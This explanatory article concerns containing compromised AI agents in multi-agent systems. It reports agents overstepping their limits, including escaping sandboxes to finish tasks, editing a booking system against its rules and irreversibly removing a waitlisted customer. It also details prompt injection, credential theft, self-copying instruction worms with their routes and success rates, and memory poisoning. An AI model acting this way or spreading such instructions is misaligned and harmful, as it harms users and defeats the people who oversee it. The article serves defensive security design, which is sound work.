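# Limiting how far one compromised AI agent can reach in a system of cooperating agents

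## What is the blast radius of a compromised agent?

The blast radius of a compromised AI agent is everything it can read, change or trigger, on its own or through other agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads some information and requests an action, then a program carries out the action and adds the result to what the model reads on the next turn. Companies now run several agents side by side, each with its own job, and let them exchange messages, write to common storage and log in to company systems. An agent is compromised when an outsider takes control of it or it goes wrong on its own, and the harm can then spread through its logins, its messages and whatever it shares with the others. Containment means keeping the blast radius small before anything goes wrong.

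### The parts of an agent system

To send an email or open a database, an agent's model produces a structured request that names the operation and its parameters, and the software around the model passes the request to a local function, a web service or a cloud account (Muruaga, 2026, *Bounded Agents*). An operation that an agent can request this way is called a tool. An ordinary program makes its calls in an order its programmer chose, but an agent's calls depend on what the model has read so far. Much of the trouble starts because that includes documents, web pages and messages from other agents that nobody has vetted.

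Agents also hold state from one turn to the next. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) includes this in its definition of an agent, along with perceiving its surroundings, planning, and acting through tools or messages to other agents. Memory here means any stored text that the agent will read again, later in the same task or weeks afterwards. To access the systems it works with, an agent needs a credential, a secret or token that proves identity or carries authority, such as an API key. A permission is a rule that allows a given agent to take a given action on a given resource. A team of agents usually also has a supervisor, the agent or program that splits a task and hands the parts to the others.

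For example, an imaginary company has five agents and five resources: a mailbox, the web, a customer database, a payment system and a file of shared notes where the agents record their findings.

| Agent | Job | Access the job needs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Splits each request and assigns the parts | Read and write the shared notes |
| Inbox agent | Reads email from outside and answers it | Read and send from the mailbox; write to the shared notes |
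| Web research agent | Looks things up | Read the web; write to the shared notes |
| Customer records agent | Finds and corrects customer entries | Read and edit customer records; write to the shared notes |
| Payments agent | Issues refunds | Use the payment system; read the shared notes |

Say a customer emails to ask for a refund on a parcel that never came. The inbox agent reads the email and writes a summary in the notes. The supervisor reads the summary, then asks the records agent to find the order and the web research agent to check the carrier's tracking page. Both write down what they find. The payments agent reads the notes and issues the refund, and the supervisor tells the inbox agent to let the customer know.

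Two of these agents continually read text written by strangers. The two with something worth stealing don't need to read any of that text directly. This separation is a good start, but the shared notes undermine it because they can carry the strangers' text from the first pair to the second.

### How an agent becomes compromised

A compromised agent is one whose actions no longer serve its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Sometimes an attacker breaks into the machine, but more often an agent can be compromised without a break-in.

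Prompt injection, an attack specific to language models, places text in an agent's input that the agent follows as if it were an instruction. Developers have made this much harder. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt in one public benchmark, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. An attacker can make that many attempts on an agent that reads email by sending it 100 emails. The success rate also depends heavily on where the text comes from. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a prompt that hid a request to send out the employee's cloud credentials among routine steps. The agent complied in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's model-level defences rely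 on what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction.

A third-party tool or agent can do the same from inside the system. Chu describes tool servers that look legitimate to the agent but hide instructions in their tool descriptions. Checking a tool before installing it gives only limited protection because, as Anthropic points out, whoever runs a remote tool can change its behaviour after the customer has approved it.

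An attacker can also use stolen credentials. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns about keys that organisations never change, share among several agents or protect poorly. Such a key lets a thief act as the agent without having to manipulate a model, and the logs record his actions as those of a trusted agent. Credentials elsewhere in the supply chain matter too. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists a case in which a compromised build credential allowed a destructive instruction into an official release of an extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant. In that case a credential problem led to an injection problem, and such overlap between causes is fairly typical.

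Finally, the model may misbehave without an attacker. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. Anthropic has seen its own models get out of a sandbox to finish a task. A sandbox is an environment meant to limit what the code inside can access. Anthropic's engineers doubt that better models will fix this. More capable models make fewer blunders but are also better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

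### Direct and indirect reach

Once an agent is compromised, what it can access matters more than how it was compromised. Its direct reach is whatever it can access with its own tools, memory and credentials. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar idea in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), where they used "domain" to mean the set of objects that a principal can currently access directly. Muruaga's formal definition of an agent's blast radius is close to this. It includes the resources within the agent's delegated scope, except those whose potential for damage exceeds what remains of a preset budget.

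In the example, the inbox agent's direct reach covers the mailbox and the notes. It cannot issue a refund, but it can claim in a note that the records agent has confirmed one. If the payments agent acts on that note, it issues the refund, even though no agent has exceeded its permissions. This is indirect reach, meaning what a compromised agent can affect by influencing other agents or the systems they share.

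Definitions based on an agent's own scope leave out the damage an attacker can do through other agents, which can be the larger part. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, argues that the damage depends on which agents an attacker can reach and what authority he can reach through them. It also depends on where he starts. The review distinguishes attackers who control only outside content, act as an authorised user, control a member of the team, or control shared infrastructure such as the coordinator or the common store. In the example, a hostile email sender and someone who has taken over the supervisor may want the same refund, but the one who controls the supervisor can request it directly.

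*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how one local failure can grow into a failure of the whole system as agents forward messages, summarise them and save them to shared memory.

The six agencies describe a hypothetical scenario with both kinds of reach. An organisation gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only on the day the agent goes live. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits all of the agent's access. The attacker can now alter contracts and approve payments, and the audit log looks normal because every action was taken under a trusted identity. The agent's broad access, granted for convenience, is direct reach. The trust that other agents place in its output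 gives it indirect reach that nobody granted.

### Risk, chance and damage

Engineers commonly treat risk as the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it would do. Better training and filters lower the chance, but the potential damage tends to grow because companies give capable agents more access. Anthropic's engineers write that by May 2026 they routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which they would have refused to do a year earlier.

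A hypothetical example shows why containment is attractive. Suppose a persistent attacker has a 5% chance of taking over the inbox agent and can then cause $200,000 in false refunds. The expected loss is $10,000. A better model that cuts the chance to 1% reduces the expected loss to $2,000. Keeping the old model but capping the refunds that anything in the inbox can trigger at $1,000 reduces it to $50. This calculation is crude, partly because it treats chance and damage as independent, when attackers prefer agents that are worth taking over. But that preference also favours the cap, which makes the agent a less valuable target.

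A limit outside the model holds whatever the model does. Muruaga argues that an agent with no tool for sending documents out cannot leak them through such a tool, regardless of what text an attacker gets into its context. Supervision offers no such guarantee. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. The automatic classifier that the company built to relieve users still lets through about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps.

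Containment also fails, usually through a route that its designers allowed on purpose. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, runs code in a sandbox that blocked most outside addresses but had to allow Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could use that route to send a user's documents to an attacker's account, even though the sandbox was working as designed. A boundary therefore doesn't guarantee safety, but engineers can inspect and test it in advance, which they cannot currently do for a model's good behaviour under pressure.

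Limiting the blast radius also has drawbacks. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), written by engineers at Google, compares it to dividing a ship into compartments so that a hole in the hull doesn't sink it. According to the book, compartments that are too large protect little, and very small ones multiply the rules that somebody has to maintain. An agent also needs some access to be useful, so it can't be contained completely.

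### Four principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder's paper is best known for its design principles, four of which are the most relevant to a team of agents.

Least privilege means that every program and every user gets only the privileges its job requires. In the example, the inbox agent can access the mailbox and add notes, but it cannot access the payment system.

Under fail-safe defaults, an agent can access only what somebody has explicitly permitted. If the company buys a payroll system next month, none of the five agents can open it until somebody grants access.

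Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. The payment system checks each refund against the payments agent's current permissions, even if it allowed an identical request a minute ago. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which a customer support agent keeps relying on an authorisation decision made at start-up. An attacker who later compromises one of the agent's components can then use account functions that should have required a fresh check.

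The principle of least common mechanism is to minimise whatever several users share and all depend on. Here the shared mechanism is the file of notes, so the company should put into it only what the agents need to exchange.

Least common mechanism covers a gap in least privilege. Four of the five agents need to write to the notes, so the false refund note would still get through even if a company limited every agent's permissions to exactly what the table lists.

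### Ambient authority

A company can also get its list of permissions right and still misjudge how far a compromised agent can reach, because of how computers commonly grant access. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". It compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone on the right list. Unix files work this way. A program requests a file by giving only its name, and the system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under. Any other code running under that account gets the same access, whatever its purpose.

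Suppose the company runs all five agents under one service account because that is easy to set up. The customer database accepts that account because the records agent needs it. If the inbox agent can run code, say to open attachments, that code can also read customer records by connecting to the database, without stealing a credential. The inbox agent can then reach more than the table shows, even though the table still describes its job correctly.

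The phishing exercise at Anthropic succeeded for a similar reason. Claude Code runs on the user's machine with access to the user's files, so it could open the file of cloud credentials if an instruction named it. Anthropic's engineers concluded that only limits on which files the agent could open and which outside addresses it could contact would have stopped the attack.

Miller and colleagues trace the problem to access lists, which in most systems name user accounts rather than individual programs, so every program running under an account has the same authority. They also connect ambient authority with the confused deputy, a program that a less privileged party leads into misusing its authority. Google has the same problem with service roles, the identities that jobs use on its network. An attacker who compromises one job can impersonate its role and read all the data open to every other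 job with that role, in effect compromising those jobs too. Google therefore advises running different jobs under different roles, even when a single team builds and operates them.

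## How does a compromise spread from one agent to the next?

A compromise can spread from one agent to another through messages, shared memory, shared credentials, or shared machines and services. Google recommends using separate roles for separate jobs, which helps limit spread through shared credentials but not through the other channels.

### The four channels

Messages are the hardest channel to close because agents need them to cooperate. Any summary the inbox agent writes may pass a stranger's instruction to other agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examines 15 academic schemes for trading with language models and finds that 10 pass free text between agents. Agents may also trust each other too much. *When Child Inherits* (2026) cites evidence that a model can resist an injected instruction but comply when another agent makes the same request.

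Shared memory lets an agent affect others that it never contacts, as with the false refund note. Chu describes a web document that corrupts an agent's long-term memory and changes its behaviour weeks later, in a session unrelated to the original search. Jing and colleagues warn that a system is much harder to roll back once memory is involved.

When agents share credentials, a compromised agent can use another agent's access without influencing that agent. For example, a compromised inbox agent could open the customer database through a service account it shares with the records agent. The two agents exchange no messages when this happens, so a filter on their messages would not detect it.

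Agents on the same machine may be able to open each other's files or change each other's settings. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that in current agent teams, compromising one agent is enough to gain access to the underlying machine, so an attacker doesn't need to compromise the others. A compromise can also spread through a shared service. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a 2026 attack by a swarm of OpenAI agents, in which agents used exploits that others had posted on a shared message board.

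### Instructions that copy themselves

A worm is a program that replicates without human help, and agents can spread worms made of ordinary text. In *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024), a malicious instruction copied itself from agent to agent. It succeeded about 20% less often when each agent saw only part of the message history. In *Agent Smith* (2024), a single doctored image spread through chats between pairs of agents in a simulated population of up to a million.

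*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a language model access to its owner's files, command line and messaging apps. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. The researchers ran several unmodified copies that shared no files and could communicate only through a simulated chat channel. They scripted the first agent's infection and left everything after that to the models.

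The worm could reach the next agent through a web page, an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or the text of a message. A trial counted as a success only if the second agent stored the worm in its standing instructions, carried out the action attached to it after a restart, and passed the worm on in reply to a harmless prompt. The researchers tested every combination of the three routes, three attached actions and five models 50 times, for 2,250 trials in all. The worm succeeded in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, to 84% with Minimax-M2.5, the least resistant.

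| Route | Success across the five models | Average number of hops, out of a possible 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | 51% | 4.1 |
| Marketplace add-on | 82% | 4.8 |
| Message text | 55% | 3.0 |

The message route weakened soonest because each model reworded the text before sending it on, and the instruction lost some of its authority each time, whereas a web page or an add-on stays the same however many agents recommend it. Repeated attempts also helped the attacker. The worm could try each target up to three times, and it infected Kimi-K2.5 on the first attempt in 22% of trials and within three attempts in 40%. A limit on how often one agent may repeat a request to another would probably have prevented some of these infections. In 90 trials of five restarts each, no agent removed the worm after storing it.

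Zhang and colleagues then tested written warnings taken from templates that OpenClaw users share. Across the four models in this test, the worm succeeded 65% of the time without a warning and 55% with general advice to be careful. Also telling the agents that outside content, including messages, is data and not instructions made little difference overall (53%), although success through the message route fell from 59% without a warning to 40%. The strictest version also told agents never to change their own configuration at the request of a message, a web page or an add-on, but the worm still succeeded 37% of the time. The warning and the worm ended up in the same file with the same standing, and the model often followed whichever gave more concrete steps.

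Controls outside the model did better, but restricting the commands an agent could run stopped only part of the attack. The attached action never ran, so the success rate was zero by the researchers' definition. But 75% of the agents still stored the worm and 70% still passed it on, and a company that watched only for harmful commands would have missed them. A sandbox that discards file changes at the end of each session stopped all three stages. That result covers only infections that outlast a session, since an agent in the sandbox could still act on a hostile message before the session ends. The sandbox is also rarely used. Among 36 users' backup files and 14 active deployments that the researchers found on GitHub, none had turned it on.

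The worm would probably spread more slowly in real use than in these tests. Zhang and colleagues note that ordinary chat channels carry a lot of other traffic, which dilutes the worm's text, and that a human reader might notice a strange request to change a configuration file.

### Ideas that copy themselves

A worm of this kind depends on an agent following a procedure. Papadopoulos and colleagues asked whether an agent could also pass on a belief or goal by persuading other agents in ordinary conversation. They call such an idea a mind virus. They searched automatically for wordings that spread well, so their infection rates apply to selected attacks, not typical ones.

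The first experiment used six agents working on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One agent started out with an idea and could only send direct messages. A teammate counted as infected only if its final memory file clearly advocated the idea. Claude Haiku 4.5 took up harmless ideas such as a devotion to whales, while Gemini 3 Flash also took up hostile ones such as the supremacy of AI over humans. Ideas spread much less when the first agent could message only one teammate, which then had to convince the other four. When the first agent could message all five, most infections came from its own messages. Infected teammates often failed to pass the idea on.

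The second experiment tested longer chains. Two agents exchanged messages for up to ten turns each and then lost their conversation history, so an instruction could survive only in the files an agent had written. The researchers then paired the infected agents with new ones. Here the payload was an action, ranging from advertising a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. Agents that the researchers had infected by hand passed it on in 61% of meetings. Agents infected by other agents passed it on in 55% of meetings if they had saved the instruction in the file that the software loads into their prompt at every start, but in only 17% if they had saved it elsewhere. Most failures in this last group came from the spreading agent, which often didn't mention the instruction after restarting.

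An infection grows, roughly, when each infected agent meets more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the share of them it converts. At the 55% rate that takes two meetings, and at the 17% rate it takes six.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas in the agents' instructions reduced transmission to almost zero. The researchers then searched for wordings that would overcome the warning, using Claude Haiku 4.5, but none of the more than 150 new wordings spread beyond the first hop. Some warned agents persuaded the infected agent to clean its own files. Telling agents that they had met through a social network, which gave them less reason to trust each other, also lowered infection substantially. Some models resisted without these measures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the instruction even when the researchers had placed it in its own files, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude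 Haiku 4.5, so general capability is a poor predictor of resistance.

A warning nearly eliminated spread in *Mind Viruses* but left it at 37% in Zhang and colleagues' study. This may be because the studies used different models, and because Zhang and colleagues' worm could arrive through an add-on, where warnings were least effective. The wording may matter too. The warning in *Mind Viruses* told agents to be suspicious of any request to do something and pass it on, which a self-copying message almost has to include. Zhang and colleagues' templates covered links, commands and configuration files. A warning about copying takes one paragraph and seems well worth adding, but it would do nothing against an attack that needs only one hop, such as a false refund note.

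There is little sign of such outbreaks outside the laboratory. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, up to March 2026. They found about 2,000 posts, from about 400 accounts, that tried to start an outbreak, but no clear case of an idea spreading through several agents. In the most prominent attempt, seven bots wrote most of the posts, and when they stopped, the others soon stopped too.

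### A model of spread

How far a compromise spreads also depends on which agents read whose output. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from the study of epidemics to describe this. The paper follows a single false claim through a team that works in rounds, and counts an agent as having adopted the claim once it states or relies on it.

The model has four ingredients:

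- The adoption probability sᵢ(t) is the chance that agent i holds the claim in round t.
- The transmission rate β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim after reading one agent that holds it.
- The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round, whether by correcting itself, checking a source or forgetting.
- The connection matrix A records who reads whom. Its entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads the output of agent j, and 0 otherwise.

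Agent j holds the claim with probability sⱼ(t), so it converts a reader with probability βsⱼ(t) and fails to with probability 1 − βsⱼ(t). Suppose the attempts are independent. Then the chance that all the agents that i reads will fail is the product of their separate chances of failing, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

fᵢ(t) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t)).

In the next round, agent i holds the claim either because it held it already and did not drop it, or because it did not hold it and somebody has now converted it:

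sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) fᵢ(t).

For example, suppose β is 0.4, δ is 0.1, and an agent with an adoption probability of 0.2 reads two others with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. The two fail to convert it with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The agent's new adoption probability is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.28, or about 0.40, which is double what it was one round earlier.

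At the start of an outbreak all the adoption probabilities are small. Products of two small numbers hardly count, so fᵢ(t) is close to β times the sum of the probabilities of the agents that i reads, and 1 − sᵢ(t) is close to 1. If s(t) stands for the whole list of probabilities and I for the identity matrix, the rule becomes

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t).

Each round multiplies the list by the same matrix, so the matrix's largest eigenvalue determines the growth rate over many rounds. That eigenvalue is 1 − δ + βρ(A), where ρ(A), the spectral radius of A, is the size of A's largest eigenvalue. The claim therefore grows when 1 − δ + βρ(A) is above 1, that is, when **βρ(A) > δ**.

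### Stars, meshes and chains

The spectral radius ρ(A) is easy to work out for small teams, such as one with five agents. In a two-way star, a hub and four outer agents read each other, but the outer agents do not read one another. Suppose an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ gives the hub the value h and each outer agent the value x. The hub reads four agents, so λh = 4x, and each outer agent reads only the hub, so λx = h. Therefore λ² = 4, and ρ(A) is 2. In a full mesh, each agent reads the four others. If all have the same value, multiplying by A makes that value four times as large, so ρ(A) is 4. In a one-way chain, each agent reads only the one before it. Each multiplication by A moves the values one place down the chain, so after five multiplications they are all 0. Every eigenvalue is therefore 0, and so is ρ(A).

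To fit β and δ, Xie and colleagues ran 20 trials of each arrangement with five agents and five rounds. They injected a random, meaningless codeword rather than a false claim, and counted an agent as infected if its output contained that exact codeword.

| Arrangement | ρ(A) | Fitted β | Fitted δ | βρ(A) | Agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.34 | 100% |
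| Full mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |

The star and the mesh far exceed the threshold, mostly because the agents almost never dropped the codeword. It was meaningless, so they had no reason to drop it. Agents might well drop a false claim more often if someone could check it, which would make the recovery rate higher.

The criterion is misleading for the chain. With βρ(A) at 0 there should be no early growth, yet 92% of the agents had the codeword at the end. An eigenvalue describes growth over many rounds, as a claim circulates and comes back to agents that have already passed it on. In a one-way chain, the codeword passes down the four links once and never comes back, so the eigenvalue is 0 no matter how many agents the codeword reaches. For a chain, it makes more sense to count the agents downstream of the point where the error enters.

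The fitted values also cast doubt on the model, because β is supposed to describe how readily a single agent takes up a claim, yet it ranges from 0.37 in the mesh to 0.92 in the chain. Perhaps an agent that reads four messages gives each of them less weight than an agent that reads only one. If so, cutting links makes the remaining ones more influential, and spread falls less than the drop in ρ(A) suggests. Going from the mesh to the star halves ρ(A) but lowers βρ(A) only from 1.48 to 1.34. The fitting procedure also gives every agent the same starting probability, so it does not test how well the model tracks an error from a known entry point. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

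The threshold also depends on how agents make contact. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) points out that epidemic models have different thresholds when an agent reaches all its neighbours at once and when it divides a fixed amount of contact among them. Suppose each of five agents in a mesh sends one message per round to a randomly chosen colleague. Each link then carries a message only a quarter of the time, and the spectral radius falls from 4 to 1. Adding links would no longer speed up the spread, since the agents would still send the same number of messages.

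### Hubs, leaves and late corrections

In a separate test, Xie and colleagues used LangGraph and CrewAI, two toolkits for building agent teams, to set up teams of four with a supervisor at the centre. They put an outdated notice about a change of data source into the standing instructions of either the supervisor or one of the workers. The notice spread to every agent in both toolkits when it started with the supervisor, but reached only 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI when it started with a worker. A single agent is 25% of a team of four, so in many of the worker runs even the worker given the notice apparently didn't adopt it, unless the count leaves out that worker.

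*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) finds the same order with other tasks and six model families. In teams of six agents, an attacker succeeded 65% of the time from the hub of a star, 33% from within a full mesh and 24% from the edge of a star. A star is therefore safer than a mesh if the attacker starts at the edge, but more dangerous if the attacker starts at the hub. Companies can often predict where an attacker will start, because they know which agents read text from strangers.

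Teams with the same shape can still differ in how easily a compromise spreads. Xie and colleagues injected false claims that looked like routine policy or security notices into LangGraph and CrewAI teams, both arranged as a star around a supervisor. The LangGraph teams delivered a corrupted result in 98–100% of runs, and the CrewAI teams in 32–52%. The two differ in how the supervisor passes work around and what it accepts from other agents, and those details can evidently matter as much as the team's shape.

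A later correction leaves more contaminated work to find and redo. In one workflow, a correction in round 2 came after an average of 1.0 rounds' worth of contaminated work, compared with 2.9 for a correction in round 4 and 3.9 for one in round 6. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that a team becomes harder to turn around, which goes further than these figures support. The extra work is still a good reason to check claims early, before other agents build on them.

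### Checking claims on the way

Xie and colleagues propose a defence that checks the messages between agents without changing how the agents are arranged. A program between the agents splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It forwards claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender, along with the conflicting evidence. Its three modes differ in how they treat claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. The fast mode forwards them labelled as unverified. The strict mode checks all of them against outside evidence, and the balanced mode checks only those from influential agents, such as supervisors and summarisers.

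The researchers compared it with agents that reviewed their own messages, a filter that blocked whole messages, and a guard that restricted which agent could act next.

| Defence | Runs without a corrupted result | Runs with a usable, uncorrupted result | Tokens per usable, uncorrupted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Claim checks, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim checks, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
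| Claim checks, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| Whole-message filter | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Routing guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

The good results in the last two rows don't show whether the team finished its work. Blocking a whole message removes the good claims along with the bad one, and the team usually gets stuck. Detecting bad claims without blocking them barely helped, as only 3.1% of runs escaped corruption, against 2.2% with no defence. That version also used more tokens than any other in the comparison.

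In the model, the defence lowers β. For a LangGraph team in the fast mode, the fitted value fell from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents that adopted the claim fell from 80% to 18%. βρ(A) was still larger than the recovery rate δ, so by the criterion the claim would have kept spreading, but it spread so slowly that the task ended first. This may be enough for a team with a short job, but agents that run for weeks would also need a higher recovery rate.

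The defence has other weaknesses. Even in the strict mode, about 23% of the LangGraph teams' runs ended in a corrupted result when the false claim looked like a security notice. The average run took 150 to 218 seconds, depending on the mode, compared with 92 for self-review. The checks relied on a knowledge base the researchers had built for the test tasks, and a company may have no such reference for its own claims. The attackers in the study also did not adapt to the defence, which matters because *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites work in which adaptive attacks got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

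### Arranging the agents

The hub should get the most protection. The balanced mode came within two percentage points of the strict mode with little more than half the tokens, largely because it saved its token-heavy checks for influential agents. In the example, the inbox agent could send the supervisor an order number, an amount and a category instead of a free-text summary of a stranger's email. Those fields leave little room for a planted instruction. If the routing is simple enough, an ordinary program can do the supervisor's job. It won't follow instructions planted in a message, although it may still forward the message to an agent that could.

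Large groups are worth splitting. Ten agents in a full mesh have a spectral radius of 9. Two meshes of five joined by a single two-way link have a spectral radius of about 4.2, hardly more than either group alone. With the mesh's fitted values, even this is far above the threshold, so the split would not stop a false claim from spreading within a group. Its main advantage is that everything passing between the groups crosses one link, which the company can check carefully, whereas in the original mesh it would have had to watch 90 one-way links.

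Operators should remove unnecessary links between agents. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) estimates how many other agents each affected agent affects in turn. The figure was 0.86 in a ring, where agents talk only to their neighbours, and 1.21 in a network with a few highly connected agents. An outbreak tends to die out when the figure is below 1. In Zhang and colleagues' projection for 40,000 OpenClaw agents, the worm persisted even when operators cleaned half of the infected agents in every cycle, unless each agent had only one contact per cycle. The projection assumes that all agents are equally well connected, so it is weak evidence about systems where a company can choose which agents to link.

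This advice concerns how many agents a false claim reaches, not how much damage it does. Xie and colleagues measured whether agents adopted claims, not whether an attacker gained access to any system. In the example, the supervisor exchanges information with three workers, and the payments agent reads everyone's notes but writes none. The spectral radius is about 1.7. If the company stops the payments agent from reading the inbox agent's notes, the spectral radius stays the same, because the payments agent never passed anything on. But that link is the most dangerous in the team, since it connects strangers' emails to the company's money. The company should therefore start with the links that lead to agents with valuable access, even if cutting them doesn't slow the spread.

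## How can agents share memory without spreading a compromise?

Agents can share memory more safely if the system limits who may read each entry and who may write it, and records where it came from. For example, read limits alone can keep customers' addresses from the web research agent, but the payments agent will still act on a false refund note that it has permission to read.

### Why a bad entry lasts

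An agent without memory starts every task afresh, so a hostile email can affect only the task in which the agent reads it. Memory removes this protection. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, point out that filtering the current prompt does not repair harm already stored. They surveyed 435 works and found that researchers had focused more on storing and retrieving information than on controlling or removing it.

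Memory poisoning is an attack that plants a harmful entry in an agent's memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email with a false claim that the user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that saves this preference might also leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

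Their benchmark follows this process through 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack. Each task is a separate session, and the memory system retrieves entries before it starts and stores new ones after it ends. The researchers added a hostile instruction to one tool result in one session, then let the agent carry on with ordinary work. The instruction could come back if the system retrieved the original entry. It could also come back through a copy, if the agent had acted on the original and the system had then saved a record of that session. Deleting the original entry would leave the copy in place. All five memory systems tested were susceptible, and tailoring the instruction to the memory system raised attack success by roughly 2–31%. *MemSecBench* (2026) likewise found that every combination of model and agent software it tested was open to memory attacks.

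How an agent loads its memory also affects how vulnerable it is. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compares OpenClaw with Hermes, another open-source agent. Hermes copies its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the agent calls a search tool. Hermes was much more vulnerable to every class of attack, partly because of this difference and partly because it saves information more freely. In the mind virus experiments, too, an instruction spread far more often from a file that the software loaded at every start.

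One defence is to inspect each entry before storing it. *MemPoison* (2026) tests this on 1,227 cases and finds that existing checks do much worse against attacks that go beyond plainly false or hostile entries. Some entries look harmless on their own and do damage only when the agent retrieves them together or when a later event triggers them. Checking entries one at a time provides little evidence of such attacks.

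### Read limits and write limits

The memory scope of an entry is the set of agents that may read it, or the set that may write it. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), current frameworks either share all memory, which leaks private information, or give each agent a store only it can open, which stops agents from learning from each other.

Limiting which agents can read shared memory protects secrets, while limiting which can write to it protects the agents that read it from tampered entries. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a workspace with separate read and write permissions. Viewers can load the workspace, ask questions about it and add their own data, but only stewards and owners can change the original. An inbox agent with a viewer's rights could look up the company's refund rules but not change them.

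*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a system can solve one of these problems and leave the other open. It describes a shared memory that restricts reading and also checks, before an agent acts, whether the entries behind the action are fit to support it. The memory doesn't refuse bad entries when an agent writes them, so it protects readers later than a write limit would. The researchers tested it on 2,700 synthetic tasks, each with four agents in fixed roles and a proposed action at the end. In 450 of the tasks, one source was poisoned.

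| Version of the shared memory | Poisoned tasks that ended in a forbidden action | Attempted unauthorised reads that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 31% | 100% |
| Read limits based on each entry's own label | 33% | 43% |
| MAP-Graph without its check on actions | 35% | 0% |
| MAP-Graph without its read limits | 0.2% | 100% |
| Complete MAP-Graph | 0% | 0% |

MAP-Graph leaked no secrets when it ran without its check on actions, but it did nothing to stop the poisoning. With the check but no read limits, it stopped nearly all the harmful actions but allowed every unauthorised read. That version also completed slightly more tasks than the full system (96% against 95%), because the restricted entries contained useful information. A company that monitored only its agents' results would therefore have mistaken the loss of read limits for an improvement.

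The table doesn't show how much harm shared memory adds. Agents with no stored memory took a forbidden action in 34% of the poisoned tasks, so the conversation probably carried much of the poison to them.

### Governed Shared Memory

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger et al., 2026) sets out a fuller design and tests it on MemClaw, a commercial memory service whose makers are among the paper's authors. In the paper, a fleet is a group of cooperating agents, and a tenant is one customer's whole environment, which may contain several fleets. Every memory entry has one of four scopes, which the examples below apply to the imaginary company.

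| Scope | Who may read the entry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-local | One agent | The inbox agent's unfinished drafts |
| Team-shared | A defined group of agents | Findings about a refund claim |
| Tenant-global | Every agent in the customer's environment | The company's delivery times |
| Restricted | Agents that satisfy an explicit policy | Notes on a suspected fraud |

The paper defines a write as a set of five fields,

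w = (a, c, s, t, p),

where a is the agent that writes, c the content, s the scope, t the position in time and p the provenance. Provenance is the record of who wrote a piece of data and what it was derived from. Suppose agent b sends the memory a query and gets back a set of entries r. If G stands for the policies in force, the central rule is

w ∈ r ⟹ auth(b, s, G).

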